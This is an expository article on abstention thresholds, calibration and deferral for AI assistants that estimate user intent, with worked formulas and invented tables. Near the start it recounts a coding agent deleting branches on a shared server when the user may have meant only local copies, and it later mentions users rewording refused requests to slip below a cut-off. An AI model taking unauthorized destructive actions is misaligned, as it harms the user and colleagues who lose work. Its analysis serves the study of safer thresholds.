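# Abstention thresholds for inferred user intent and the calibration they require

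## What it means to act on an estimate of intent

An AI assistant seldom knows for certain what its user wants. It must estimate this from the request, and sometimes from a longer conversation or files, and then decide whether to help. An abstention threshold is a cut-off on that estimate that determines whether the assistant goes ahead or abstains. Abstaining can mean asking a question, giving limited help, handing the decision to someone else or refusing.

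OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The user could be planning a Fourth of July show, doing a school project or building a bomb, and the assistant can't tell which from the question. Such a request is dual-use, meaning that the same answer serves legitimate and harmful purposes. The assistant faces a purpose question, namely whether the user means to cause harm.

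Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a programmer told a coding agent (an AI system that runs commands on the user's behalf) to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a code base, and they exist both on the programmer's own machine and on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, but the user may have meant only the local copies. The authorization question is whether the user wanted and permitted this action, and it arises even though nobody suspects the user of bad intent.

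In both cases, the system uses evidence, mainly the wording of the request, to form an intent estimate. This is a score or probability attached to a statement about the user, such as "this person means to hurt someone" or "this person wanted the shared branches gone". When the estimate crosses a threshold, the system no longer goes ahead automatically and instead chooses among several responses.

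*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, described LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to open the calendar. LookOut computed p(G|E), the probability that the user had goal G (to schedule something) given evidence E (the text of the message), and compared it with two thresholds. Below the lower one it did nothing, between the two it asked the user, and above the upper one it drafted the appointment. The thresholds could change because they depended on how good or bad each outcome would be for the user. For example, an unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work, so the threshold for acting rises.

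Current systems are often less tidy, but a guard model, a separate model that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe, can at least produce a number. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual method, which is to normalize the raw scores z that the model assigns to the words "safe" and "unsafe" as its next output.

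$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

Whether anyone should read the result as a probability is an empirical question. Other systems give no number. The permission checker in Claude Code's auto mode, a model that approves or blocks the agent's commands in the user's place, first outputs only a yes or no. A chatbot that has learned to refuse has a cut-off that is implicit in its weights. These systems still have a threshold in the sense that their behavior changes somewhere between a plainly innocent request and a plainly harmful one. But without a stated probability there is nothing to calibrate, so one can only count errors.

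### The possible responses

Most of what assistants do with a doubtful request falls under six heads.

| Response | Firework question | "Clean up old branches" |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Give the figures | Delete the branches on the server |
| Ask | Ask what the display is for | Ask whether the user meant local or shared branches |
| Limit the answer | Explain general safety rules, without figures | List the candidates, delete nothing |
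| Fall back to a weaker model | Let a less capable model answer | Little use: a weaker model can delete the same branches |
| Pass to a reviewer | Hold the request for a moderator | Hold the command for a person's approval |
| Refuse | Decline | Block the command |

Asking the user what they intend works better for the branch request than for the firework request. "Clean up old branches" leaves out something the agent needs to know, and the user can supply it and has no reason to lie. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, tells the assistant to work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and to ask where appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also expects agents to fill in missing details while controlling side effects, so they cannot ask about everything. Asking helps less with the firework because a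 bomb-maker will say that it is for a show. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) acknowledges that Claude typically cannot verify such claims, but adds that an unverified reason can still make a harmless reading more or less likely, and that someone who lies to get help takes on part of the responsibility.

OpenAI's safe-completion training is based on limiting the answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) places this option between a direct answer and a refusal that offers alternatives. Within this broad category, *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu et al., 2026) distinguishes a high-level answer that stays on the risky topic from a concrete answer to a safer task. For the firework, the concrete answer might be a checklist of questions for the supplier. LookOut did something similar in a harmless setting, showing the whole week when it could not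 determine the day of a meeting.

Falling back to another model is a newer option. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a less capable Opus model may answer a flagged request to Claude Fable 5 or 5.1. Auto mode stops the agent and turns to the human for review after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

### Calibration

A score of 0.8 is a poor basis for a threshold unless it means what it appears to mean. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the requests scored 0.8 for harmful purpose, about 80% should turn out to be harmful. For a classifier f with two classes, Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, write the condition as

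$$P(Y = + \mid f(X) = s) = s \quad \text{for every } s \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where Y = + stands for a positive case, here a harmful or unauthorized one. A single case cannot confirm or refute this. If a request scored 0.8 turns out to be innocent, the score was not thereby wrong, and it takes a long run of cases to find out.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts n verdicts into M bins by confidence, meaning the probability that the system gives to the label it chose. In each bin B one takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and then one averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

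$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,acc(B_m) - conf(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here are 100 invented verdicts in three bins.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 20 | 0.60 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 30 | 0.75 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 50 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.10. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the system is wrong one time in five, although its confidence implies an error rate of one in twenty.

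ECE is convenient but easy to over-interpret. Its value depends on the choice of bins. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) illustrates this by sorting nine cases first into five bins and then into ten. ECE is also an average, so it can hide a large error near the score where a threshold is set. In a 30-case teaching example from Silva Filho and colleagues, the ECE is 0.19, but in one bin the scores average 0.77 and only 29% of the cases are positive. A threshold of 0.75 would rely on the worst-calibrated scores in that example.

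ECE can also mislead when a threshold is set on intent, because it pools verdicts of "harmful" with verdicts of "safe", and their errors can cancel. Suppose a guard model gives 50 requests a harm score of 0.1, and none is harmful. It gives another 50 a score of 0.9, and 40 of them are harmful. All 100 verdicts have a confidence of 0.9, and 90 are correct, so the ECE is zero. Yet both scores are off by 0.1, and 20% of the requests scored at 0.9 are harmless, twice the share that score implies. Silva Filho and colleagues distinguish this confidence version of ECE from a binary version, which compares the average score for the positive class with the observed share of positives. The binary version gives 0.1 in this example and is more relevant to a threshold on harm, though Liu and colleagues use the confidence version to define ECE for guard models.

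### Counting the errors

A small table of invented cases makes the other quantities easier to see. A permission checker scores ten actions that a coding agent proposes. Each score is the estimated probability that the user did not authorize the action, and the threshold is 0.40.

| Action | Score | Did the user authorize it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | Yes | Goes ahead |
| B | 0.05 | Yes | Goes ahead |
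| C | 0.10 | Yes | Goes ahead |
| D | 0.15 | Yes | Goes ahead |
| E | 0.20 | No | Goes ahead |
| F | 0.30 | Yes | Goes ahead |
| G | 0.45 | Yes | Stopped |
| H | 0.60 | No | Stopped |
| I | 0.70 | Yes | Stopped |
| J | 0.90 | No | Stopped |

- **Base rate:** the share of harmful or unauthorized cases in the traffic. Here it is 3 in 10.
- **Coverage:** the share of cases on which the system acts, 6 in 10.
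- **Selective risk:** the error rate among the cases on which it acts. One of the six (action E) was unauthorized, so the selective risk is 17%.
- **Miss rate:** the share of harmful or unauthorized cases that the system lets through, 1 in 3. Engineers also call it the false-negative rate.
- **False-block rate:** the share of legitimate cases that it stops, 2 in 7 or 29%. The other name is false-positive rate.
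- **Ranking:** how well the scores put riskier cases above safer ones, whatever their numerical values. There are 21 ways to pair an unauthorized action with an authorized one, and in 17 of them the unauthorized action has the higher score. That share, 0.81, is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Moving the threshold improves some of these measures and worsens others. At 0.18, only actions A to D go ahead, so the miss rate and selective risk drop to zero, but coverage falls to 40% and the false-block rate rises to 43%. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes the whole performance of an abstaining classifier by its risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk at every level of coverage. Such a classifier abstains only when it is unsure, so labeling a request "harmful"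 with high confidence counts as an answer. For an assistant, it makes more sense to count a refusal as an abstention too, because the user goes without the help.

The base rate deserves more attention than it tends to get. If the same checker is used in a workplace where only 3 proposals in 1,000 are unauthorized, and its miss rate and false-block rate stay the same, selective risk drops to about 0.14%, but more than 99% of the blocks fall on legitimate actions. Anthropic applies similar reasoning in its instructions, where it suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose a response to all of them. The tolerable share of bad actors depends on how much damage each could do. Claude can probably tell users which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed, because most people who ask are curious or careful and the information is easy to find.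 It should decline some other tasks even if only one user in a million could do harm with them.

### Ranking without calibration

Good ranking and good calibration are separate achievements. Take six requests, three innocent and then three harmful, and two lists of scores for harm:

- List 1: 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98
- List 2: 0.002, 0.003, 0.005, 0.095, 0.097, 0.098

Both lists rank the requests perfectly, since every harmful request scores higher than every innocent one. With five equal bins, the binary ECE of List 1 is about 0.03. In List 2, where each score is a tenth of its counterpart, all six fall in the lowest bin. Their average score is 0.05, but half the requests are harmful, so the ECE is 0.45. A threshold of 0.5 sorts List 1 without error but lets through every harmful request in List 2.

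List 2 would work with a threshold of 0.05, but finding that threshold requires a set of requests whose true purpose is known, and the designer has to repeat the search whenever the harm from either error or the base rate changes. If the scores are calibrated, the designer can calculate the threshold from the harm each error does and adjust it after such changes without a new search.

Correcting the scores by rescaling them does not improve how they rank requests. Multiplying the scores in List 2 by ten gives List 1 and leaves the requests in the same order. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) make the general point in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that rescaling that preserves the order of scores does little for a classifier that accepts the wrong cases. Scores can also be calibrated without distinguishing between requests. If half of all requests are harmful and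 a system scores every one 0.5, its ECE is zero even though its scores are all the same.

### When the label is an intention

The standard definition of an abstaining classifier, which Rabanser and Papernot trace to Chow's 1957 work, pairs a classifier h with a confidence score g. The pair outputs h(x) when g is at or above a threshold, and otherwise outputs nothing. Every quantity above, and every theorem about such pairs, depends on each input x having a correct label y. The question is which of these results still hold when y is what a person intends.

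Nobody observes the firework user's purpose, so researchers label it by reading the same words that the classifier reads. Yuan and colleagues assigned intent from the prompt alone and call it "relatively subjective", giving "exploit this buffer overflow" (a request to attack a software flaw) as an example. Pavlovic notes that the common calibration measures assume a true label, and that where annotators disagree one can calibrate against the spread of their votes. Scores calibrated this way agree with the readers, who may all be wrong about the user. In the branches example, the programmer can say what they meant, but may never have thought about the shared copies until the agent asked. In that case, there was no intention to estimate.

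People also choose their words, and can choose them to hide their intent. Yuan and colleagues give two versions of the firework prompt that ask for the same information, but one sounds more like a plan to set something off. Uppaal and colleagues build benign, dual-use and malicious versions of one task, so the topic cannot explain a change in a model's response. A malicious user can send the benign version, whereas a photograph in an ordinary image classification task is not altered to mislead the classifier.

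The available evidence bears unequally on this question, and each kind shows something different. A theorem shows what follows if its assumptions hold. A laboratory test of a classifier shows how well its scores match annotators' labels, and an experiment on language models or agents shows how they behave on tasks whose right answers the researchers fixed beforehand. A product test shows how one version handled the cases the testers chose. A trial with human approvers shows how well people do the job that a permission checker takes over. A company's own records show what happened in service, as far as the company noticed and counted it.

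## Theory of the reject option: where the threshold goes and what calibration it needs

The theory of classifiers that may decline to answer began with machines that read printed characters, some of which were ambiguous between two letters because of worn print or scanner noise. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) had the designer assign a loss to each consequence of the system's decisions and defined the best rule as the one with the lowest expected loss. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, added a general relation between such a system's error rate and its reject rate.

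If all errors cost the same, the rule is short. The system works out the probability of each class and rejects the input if even the highest probability is below a threshold T. An assistant's errors differ a lot in cost, so a more general version is needed, which Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state as follows. For each possible answer ŷ to input x, average the loss ℓ over the labels y that could be true, take the answer with the smallest average, and abstain if even that exceeds the cost ε of abstaining:

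$$r^*(x) = \min_{\hat y} \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\ell(y,\hat y), \qquad \text{abstain if } r^*(x) > \varepsilon$$

This yields a threshold for the purpose question and another for the authorization question.

### The threshold for a harmful purpose

Let p be the probability that the user means harm. The loss is H for helping a harmful user, B for blocking a legitimate one, and d for handing the request to a reviewer who resolves it.

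| Response | Cost if the user means harm | Cost if the user is legitimate | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | H | 0 | pH |
| Block | 0 | B | (1 − p)B |
| Hand over | d | d | d |

Complying is cheaper than handing over when pH < d, which means p < d/H. Blocking is cheaper than handing over when (1 − p)B < d, which means p > 1 − d/B. Between these two values the assistant should hand over. The middle region exists only if d/H is smaller than 1 − d/B, and this rearranges to

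$$d < \frac{HB}{H+B}$$

When H = B = 1, the cut-offs are d and 1 − d, which is equivalent to Chow's single threshold T = 1 − d on the probability of the more likely class.

Suppose that H = 1000, B = 1 and d = 0.2. The assistant should comply below 0.0002 (one in 5,000), block above 0.8 and send everything in between to a reviewer. Without a reviewer, it would use a single cut-off at B/(H + B), or about 0.001. The reviewer takes the requests between 0.0002 and 0.001 that the assistant would otherwise have answered, and those between 0.001 and 0.8 that it would have refused.

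The middle region covers most of the scale, which is a problem if the wording of a request reveals little about intent. Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask how much energy ignites a firework display is planning an attack, and nothing in the question distinguishes that person from the rest. Then p is 0.001 for everyone who asks, and every such question goes to the reviewer.

When H is much larger than B, HB/(H + B) is close to B, so handing over is worthwhile only if d, the loss from the review, is smaller than the loss from turning away one legitimate user, however severe the harm. A legitimate user of a free chatbot may lose only a minute when refused, so d is probably larger than B for human review, and under the theory the chatbot should simply refuse above 0.001. Handing over is easier to justify for a coding agent whose user is at the keyboard, because a quick approval keeps d small.

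Each additional response adds a row to the table. Suppose a limited answer has a loss of 50 if the user means harm, because it still helps them a little, and 0.1 if the user is legitimate. It then has the lowest expected loss for p between about 0.0001 and 0.002, and the reviewer sees only requests with p between 0.002 and 0.8.

### Where calibration matters, and how many cases it takes to check it

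A wrong probability does damage only if it puts a request on the wrong side of a threshold. Here are three miscalibrated scores under the costs above.

| Score | True rate of harm | Response chosen | Best response | Gap | Extra cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | Hand over | Hand over | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | Block | Hand over | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | Comply | Hand over | 0.0009 | 0.80 |

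The first two errors would show up in the binary ECE, but the third, which causes by far the largest loss, would barely change it. If the true rate is q, complying when one should have handed over adds a loss of H(q − d/H), and blocking when one should have handed over adds a loss of B(1 − d/B − q). For the same distance between q and the cut-off, the added loss is H/B times as large at the lower cut-off as at the upper one, here 1,000 times. So the scores most need to be accurate near 0.0002.

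Confirming such a low rate takes a lot of data. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a simple formula to surgeons: if a complication has not occurred in n patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n. Setting 3/n to 0.0002 gives n = 15,000. For other values of H and d, n = 3H/d.

A sample of 15,000 requests is enough only if none of them turns out to be harmful. A single harmful one raises the number needed to about 23,700. Even if the true rate is half the cut-off, a sample of 15,000 has only a 22% chance of containing no harmful request. The sample must also consist of requests that score just below the cut-off, since a sample of everything the assistant answers would mix them with plainly innocent ones. A large service has plenty of such requests, but finding out what 15,000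 users meant to do is hard.

### The threshold for an unclear request

When a request is unclear and nobody suspects the user, the choice is between acting on the likeliest reading and asking. Let c be the assistant's confidence in that reading, a the cost of asking and w the cost of acting on a wrong reading. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − c)w, so the assistant should act if

$$c \ge 1 - \frac{a}{w}$$

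With a = 1 and w = 10, the assistant should act when its confidence is at least 0.9. Raising w to 1000 raises the threshold to 0.999. If a mistake is less harmful than a question, the threshold is below zero and the assistant should never ask.

In practice w depends largely on whether the user can undo the action. If an agent deletes a programmer's local copy of a branch that is still on the server, the programmer can restore it in a minute, but if it deletes the only copy of a colleague's work, perhaps nobody can. An agent that is 95% sure what "clean up old branches" means should therefore delete the branch in the first case and ask in the second.

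These thresholds are also easier to check than the one for harm. By the same rule of three, supporting a threshold of 0.9 takes about 30 cases without a wrong reading, and supporting a threshold of 0.999 takes about 3,000.

The formula assumes that every wrong reading has the same loss, which is false in the branches example. Suppose the agent gives 70% to "local copies" and 30% to "shared copies", and asking has a loss of 1. Deleting local copies when the user meant the shared ones has a loss of 2, because the user has to repeat the request. Deleting shared copies by mistake has a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is then 0.6 for deleting the local copies and 700 for deleting the shared ones, so the agent should delete the local copies without asking, even though its confidence is only 0.7. If it gives 90% to "shared copies", the expected loss is 1.8 for deleting the local copies, 100 for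 deleting the shared ones and still 1 for asking, so it should ask. The general rule of Franc and colleagues covers both cases because it compares the expected losses of the possible actions and doesn't need a single w.

The formula also assumes that the user's answer resolves the doubt. If the answer leads to the right action only with probability s, the expected loss from asking is a + (1 − s)w, and the threshold falls to s − a/w. With a = 1, w = 1000 and s = 0.99, the agent should act at 0.989 rather than 0.999. Users who approve without reading would lower the threshold further, which is uncomfortable because it gives the agent less reason to ask inattentive users.

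### Setting a threshold without naming costs

Few designers could say what H is. Franc and colleagues point out that the costs of an error and of a rejection may be in different physical units, and *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* gives the example of an autopilot that may hand control back to the driver. One way to avoid specifying H is to fix a rate and optimize the rest, as Chow's 1957 paper did in seeking the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate.

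El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied which combinations of selective risk and coverage a learner can reach. They show that a learner can avoid all errors on the cases it accepts if it keeps every rule in its repertoire that fits the training data and answers only where all of these rules agree. For a finite repertoire, the share of cases it rejects shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples, and no other error-free strategy accepts more. For an infinite repertoire there may be no such guarantee. Even for classifiers that separate two classes with a straight line, El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a distribution on which any error-free learner must reject everything.

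The proof assumes a noise-free setting, in which the input determines the label and one of the learner's rules is exactly right. A show organizer and a bomb-maker can type the same firework question, so no rule based only on the question is right for both. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call abstention in such cases ambiguity rejection and note that more training data does not help if the input lacks the deciding information. They distinguish it from novelty rejection, which applies to inputs unlike anything in the training data. Chow's rule handles ambiguity, but an unfamiliar request, such as one in a cipher, may get a confident and baseless score. Such a request needs a separate check of how closely it resembles the training data.

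*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* gives a guarantee that tolerates noise. The designer names a target error rate and a small probability δ of missing it. The algorithm sorts labelled cases by the classifier's confidence and searches for a threshold that accepts as many as possible. At each candidate threshold, with k errors among the n accepted cases, it computes the highest error rate b that is still compatible with so few errors:

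$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j} = \delta$$

With no errors, this becomes (1 − b)ⁿ = δ, and δ = 0.05 gives b ≈ 3/n, which is the rule of three again. The algorithm divides δ by the number of search steps because the search tries several thresholds on the same data. If the true error rate must stay below 0.0002, this correction raises the number of error-free cases required from 15,000 to about 28,500.

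The paper tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that misclassified 6.5% of them. It used half of the roughly 10,000 validation images to set the threshold and the other half to test it, with δ = 0.001.

| Target error rate | Error rate on test images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92% | 79% |
| 2% | 1.49% | 85% |
| 5% | 4.86% | 96% |

The guarantee held at every target, and abstaining on a fifth of the images cut the error rate to a seventh of its original value. But with 5,000 labelled images and this δ, even a sample with no errors could not have certified an error rate below about 0.19%, which is more than nine times the cut-off in the worked example.

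A target for the average error rate is also a weaker requirement than a cut-off based on costs. Franc and colleagues prove that the optimal threshold for a target risk equals that target plus a non-negative constant, so the system can accept cases whose individual risk is above the target. Suppose 9,000 requests carry no risk and 1,000 carry a risk of 0.002 each. The average risk is 0.0002, so a system with that target can answer all 10,000. With H = 1000 and d = 0.2, answering the 1,000 risky requests has an expected cost of 2,000, while handing them over costs 200.

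Language-model researchers often take the coverage approach. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes a system that splits a scientific claim into conditions, scores the evidence for and against each, and abstains if its confidence is below a threshold. Abstaining on low-confidence claims cut the error rate substantially at moderate coverage for all six models tested, though their raw accuracies differed little. The paper gives false support the largest penalty, false refutation the next largest, and abstaining none. Under Chow's rule, a system that can abstain without penalty should answer only when it is certain, so the threshold has to come from a coverage requirement rather than from these penalties.

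### What each kind of threshold needs from the scores

How good the probabilities must be depends on how the designer sets the threshold.

| Use of the threshold | What the scores must get right |
|---|---|
| Act on a fixed share of cases, for example because reviewers can take only 5% | The order of the cases |
| Keep the error rate among accepted cases below a target | The order, with a labelled sample from the same traffic to find the threshold |
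| Apply a cut-off calculated from costs | The probabilities near the cut-off |
| Apply costs that vary from case to case | The probabilities across the whole range, for each kind of case |

The first two rows rest on a proof by Franc and colleagues. They show that cost-based thresholds, target error rates and target coverages all lead to the same form of rule, which accepts a case if its expected loss is below some value and breaks ties at random. Any score that ranks cases by expected loss is enough to build such a rule. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* uses confidence scores that meet this need, and stresses that they are not probabilities in any strict sense.

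If an assistant judging intent can only comply or hand over, the expected loss of complying is pH, so it only needs to rank requests by p. If it can also block, the expected loss of the better choice between complying and blocking rises with p up to about 0.001 in the worked example, then falls because blocking becomes safer as p grows. A request with p = 0.001 is then a better candidate for review than one with p = 0.5. Sorting requests by p does not show where this peak lies, so when wrongly complying and wrongly blocking carry different losses, even a fixed-coverage rule needs some calibration or some labelled data.

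Chow's rule is fragile in the case shown in the third row. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) give an example with two overlapping classes, where the system overestimates the probability of one and underestimates the other in the overlap. No single threshold then produces the right rejections, but a higher threshold for the overestimated class and a lower one for the other does. They tested this on 10,944 pixels from images of farmland near Feltwell in England, with five types of ground cover and two classifiers. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than Chow's rule at every rejection rate up to 20% for one classifier, and similar results for the other.

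This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Fumera and colleagues chose the separate thresholds on the test pixels. The new rule also allows equal thresholds, so the best separate thresholds can never do worse than equal ones on the data used to choose them. However, Tortorella (2007), in *An Empirical Comparison of Ideal and Empirical ROC-Based Reject Rules*, also found Chow's rule unsuitable when the probability estimates were unreliable. The alternative in those experiments was a rule based on the ROC curve, which plots the share of positive cases caught against the share of negative ones wrongly flagged at every threshold. For an assistant, a cut-off of 0.0002 computed from costs therefore deserves little trust until someone has checked it on labelled requests, and it may need separate values for "harmful" and "safe" verdicts.

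When costs vary from case to case, calibration on average is not enough, because scores can be right overall and wrong for the high-cost cases. Suppose 10,000 requests all score 0.001 and exactly 10 are harmful, so the score is right overall. 1,000 of the requests concern explosives, with H = 100, and 6 of these are harmful. The other 9,000 concern petty fraud, with H = 10, and 4 of these are harmful. With d = 0.2, the cut-off d/H is 0.002 for explosives and 0.02 for fraud. The score is below both, so the assistant complies with every request. But the true rate of harmful requests about explosives is 0.006, three times the cut-off, so the assistant should have handed those requests over.

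A stricter standard called multicalibration would catch this. Rabanser and Papernot explain that it requires the scores to match outcomes within each of many subgroups as well as overall. If the subgroups include every level of cost, a designer can compute each cut-off from its own H. Each subgroup needs its own check, so the number of labelled cases needed grows with the number of subgroups.

### The distance to an ideal selective classifier

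To assess how well a classifier orders its answers, Rabanser and Papernot compare it with an oracle that accepts all of the classifier's correct answers before any of its wrong ones. If the classifier is right in 80% of cases, the oracle makes no errors up to 80% coverage. At 90% coverage it must accept some errors, and its accuracy falls to 0.8/0.9, or 89%. The gap at a given coverage is the oracle's accuracy minus the classifier's.

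They attribute the gap to five sources. Some inputs do not determine their label, so even the best possible classifier sometimes errs on them. The model may be too weak to match that classifier. The confidence scores may rank cases in the wrong order. The finite test sample adds random error, which shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. The fifth source combines imperfect training with any difference between the training data and the data in use.

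Each source has a different remedy, and recalibration is a poor one. The usual method is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant T before normalizing them into probabilities. A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, which corrects overconfidence and lowers the ECE. With two classes, this doesn't change how cases rank by confidence, so the gap stays the same. With three or more classes, the ranking can change. Rabanser and Papernot construct two inputs whose top probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512 at T = 1, but 0.411 and 0.428 at T = 3. Such swaps are rare and require closely matched scores.

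Their experiments support this. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling lowered the ECE of three networks of different sizes but barely changed the gap. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because averaging reorders the cases. Some calibration methods do harm. Histogram binning, for example, gives every case in a bin the same score, which erases the order within the bin.

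Temperature scaling can matter a great deal if the cut-off is based on costs, even for a guard model with only two classes, "safe" and "unsafe". With T = 2, a request that scored 0.0002 scores 0.014, and an assistant with the costs above would hand over requests it used to answer. Rabanser and Papernot's result therefore applies to the first two rows of the table and does not weaken the case for calibration in the other two.

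Rabanser and Papernot also suggest a way to test whether the ranking could be better. A second model is trained to predict the classifier's errors from its internal features. If this predictor beats the classifier's own confidence, the features contain information about errors that the confidence doesn't capture. On CIFAR-10 the predictor gained almost nothing. On CIFAR-100 it gained a lot over plain and temperature-scaled scores, but almost nothing over the averaged networks. Rabanser and Papernot derive a bound on the ranking error from this gain, but their proof omits a factor of 1/coverage, so the true bound is looser for systems that accept few cases.

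A small set of tests on language models gave similar results. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the gap averaged over all coverages was 0.107 for the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and 0.082 for the 12-billion-parameter version. The smaller model's gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. The researchers sorted the questions by how much people and language models agreed on them, so this measure of noise may partly reflect difficulty. If the pattern carries over to intent, a larger model would help with requests that contain enough clues but do little for those that don't.

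This analysis is of limited use for intent, for two reasons. First, its oracle knows which answers are right, and a system that reads only the words cannot approach it when people with different purposes write identical requests. A large gap may then reflect the requests more than the quality of the scores. Second, the analysis treats all errors as equally serious. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that weighting errors unequally would require a new bound, and a decision about harm, with its ratio of 1,000 to 1, is an extreme case.

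They also tested the classifiers on changed data. They added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images at several levels of severity, and they ran a cancer detector on tissue images from a different hospital than the one that supplied its training data. The gap widened as the corruption grew more severe, and also at the new hospital. The classifiers gave wrong answers with high confidence, so abstaining no longer removed the difficult cases. This is worse than a drop in accuracy alone, because the threshold is supposed to protect against errors.

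### What the results assume

All of these results depend on conditions that hold reasonably well for printed characters and may not hold for users.

- Each case has a definite label that someone can eventually learn. The rule of three and the search for a threshold both count errors against such labels, which for intent are often only a reader's judgment.
- The costs are known. The lower cut-off is inversely proportional to H, so an H that is ten times too low makes the cut-off ten times too high. If helping a harmful user costs 10,000 and not 1,000, the assistant should comply only below 0.00002, and a clean check takes 150,000 cases.
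- The traffic is stable. The guarantee in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* requires labelled cases drawn independently from the same distribution as the cases the system will later meet. A change in the base rate alone can break it, although a designer who knows the new rate can correct for that.
- Users do not react to the rule. El-Yaniv and Wiener do allow for an adversary, who knows the learning method and picks the worst possible distribution of cases, but this adversary moves once, before the training data arrive. A user whom the assistant has refused can reword the request and try again until the score falls below the cut-off. The requests just below the cut-off then contain more harmful ones than they did when the designer checked them.

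The operator also has to apply the threshold honestly. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty signals to hide errors or deny service while its accuracy stays high. An operator could turn away unwanted users and claim that the model was uncertain. Rabanser proposes combining an audit of the model's calibration with cryptographic proof that the audited model is the one in use.

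## Theory of learning to defer: who takes over, and whether that party decides better

Chow's rule assigns a fixed loss to handing a case over, whoever receives it and however well they decide. The worked example in the previous section did the same, with a loss of 0.2 for handing a request to a reviewer who always resolves it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dropped this assumption and called the result learning to defer. In their setup, a model either decides a case or passes it to an outside decision-maker, such as a judge or a doctor. The decision-maker may know things the model doesn't, but may also be biased or inconsistent, so the designer should minimize the combined errors of the two. Madras and colleagues prove that the older theory is the special case in which the decision-maker's loss is the same on every case.

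### The deferral rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the problem its usual form. For an input x with true label y, the system can give its own answer ŷ, or it can pay a fee c and let an expert's decision e stand. It should defer when the expert's expected loss plus the fee is lower than its own expected loss:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(y,e)\mid x] + c \;<\; \min_{\hat y}\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(y,\hat y)\mid x]$$

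If every error counts as a loss of 1, the system should defer when the expert's chance of being right, minus the fee for consulting the expert, exceeds the system's confidence in its best answer. With a fee of 0.02, for example, the expert's chance of being right must exceed the system's confidence by more than 0.02. A confidence threshold of 0.80 instead makes the system defer whenever its confidence is below 0.80, regardless of how accurate the expert is.

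| System's confidence | Expert's accuracy on such cases | Confidence threshold | Deferral rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.90 | Hand over | Hand over |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | Hand over | Decide |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | Decide | Hand over |

Madras and colleagues illustrate the middle row with a model that screens for melanoma and is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at spotting these, the model should decide such cases despite its uncertainty.

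The same reasoning changes the thresholds for a harmful purpose. Suppose the reviewer misses a share m of harmful requests and blocks a share f of legitimate ones, whatever score the request had. Handing over then has an expected cost of d + pmH + (1 − p)fB, where p, H and B are as before and d covers only the review itself. It is the best choice for some value of p only if

$$d < \frac{HB}{H+B}\,(1 - m - f)$$

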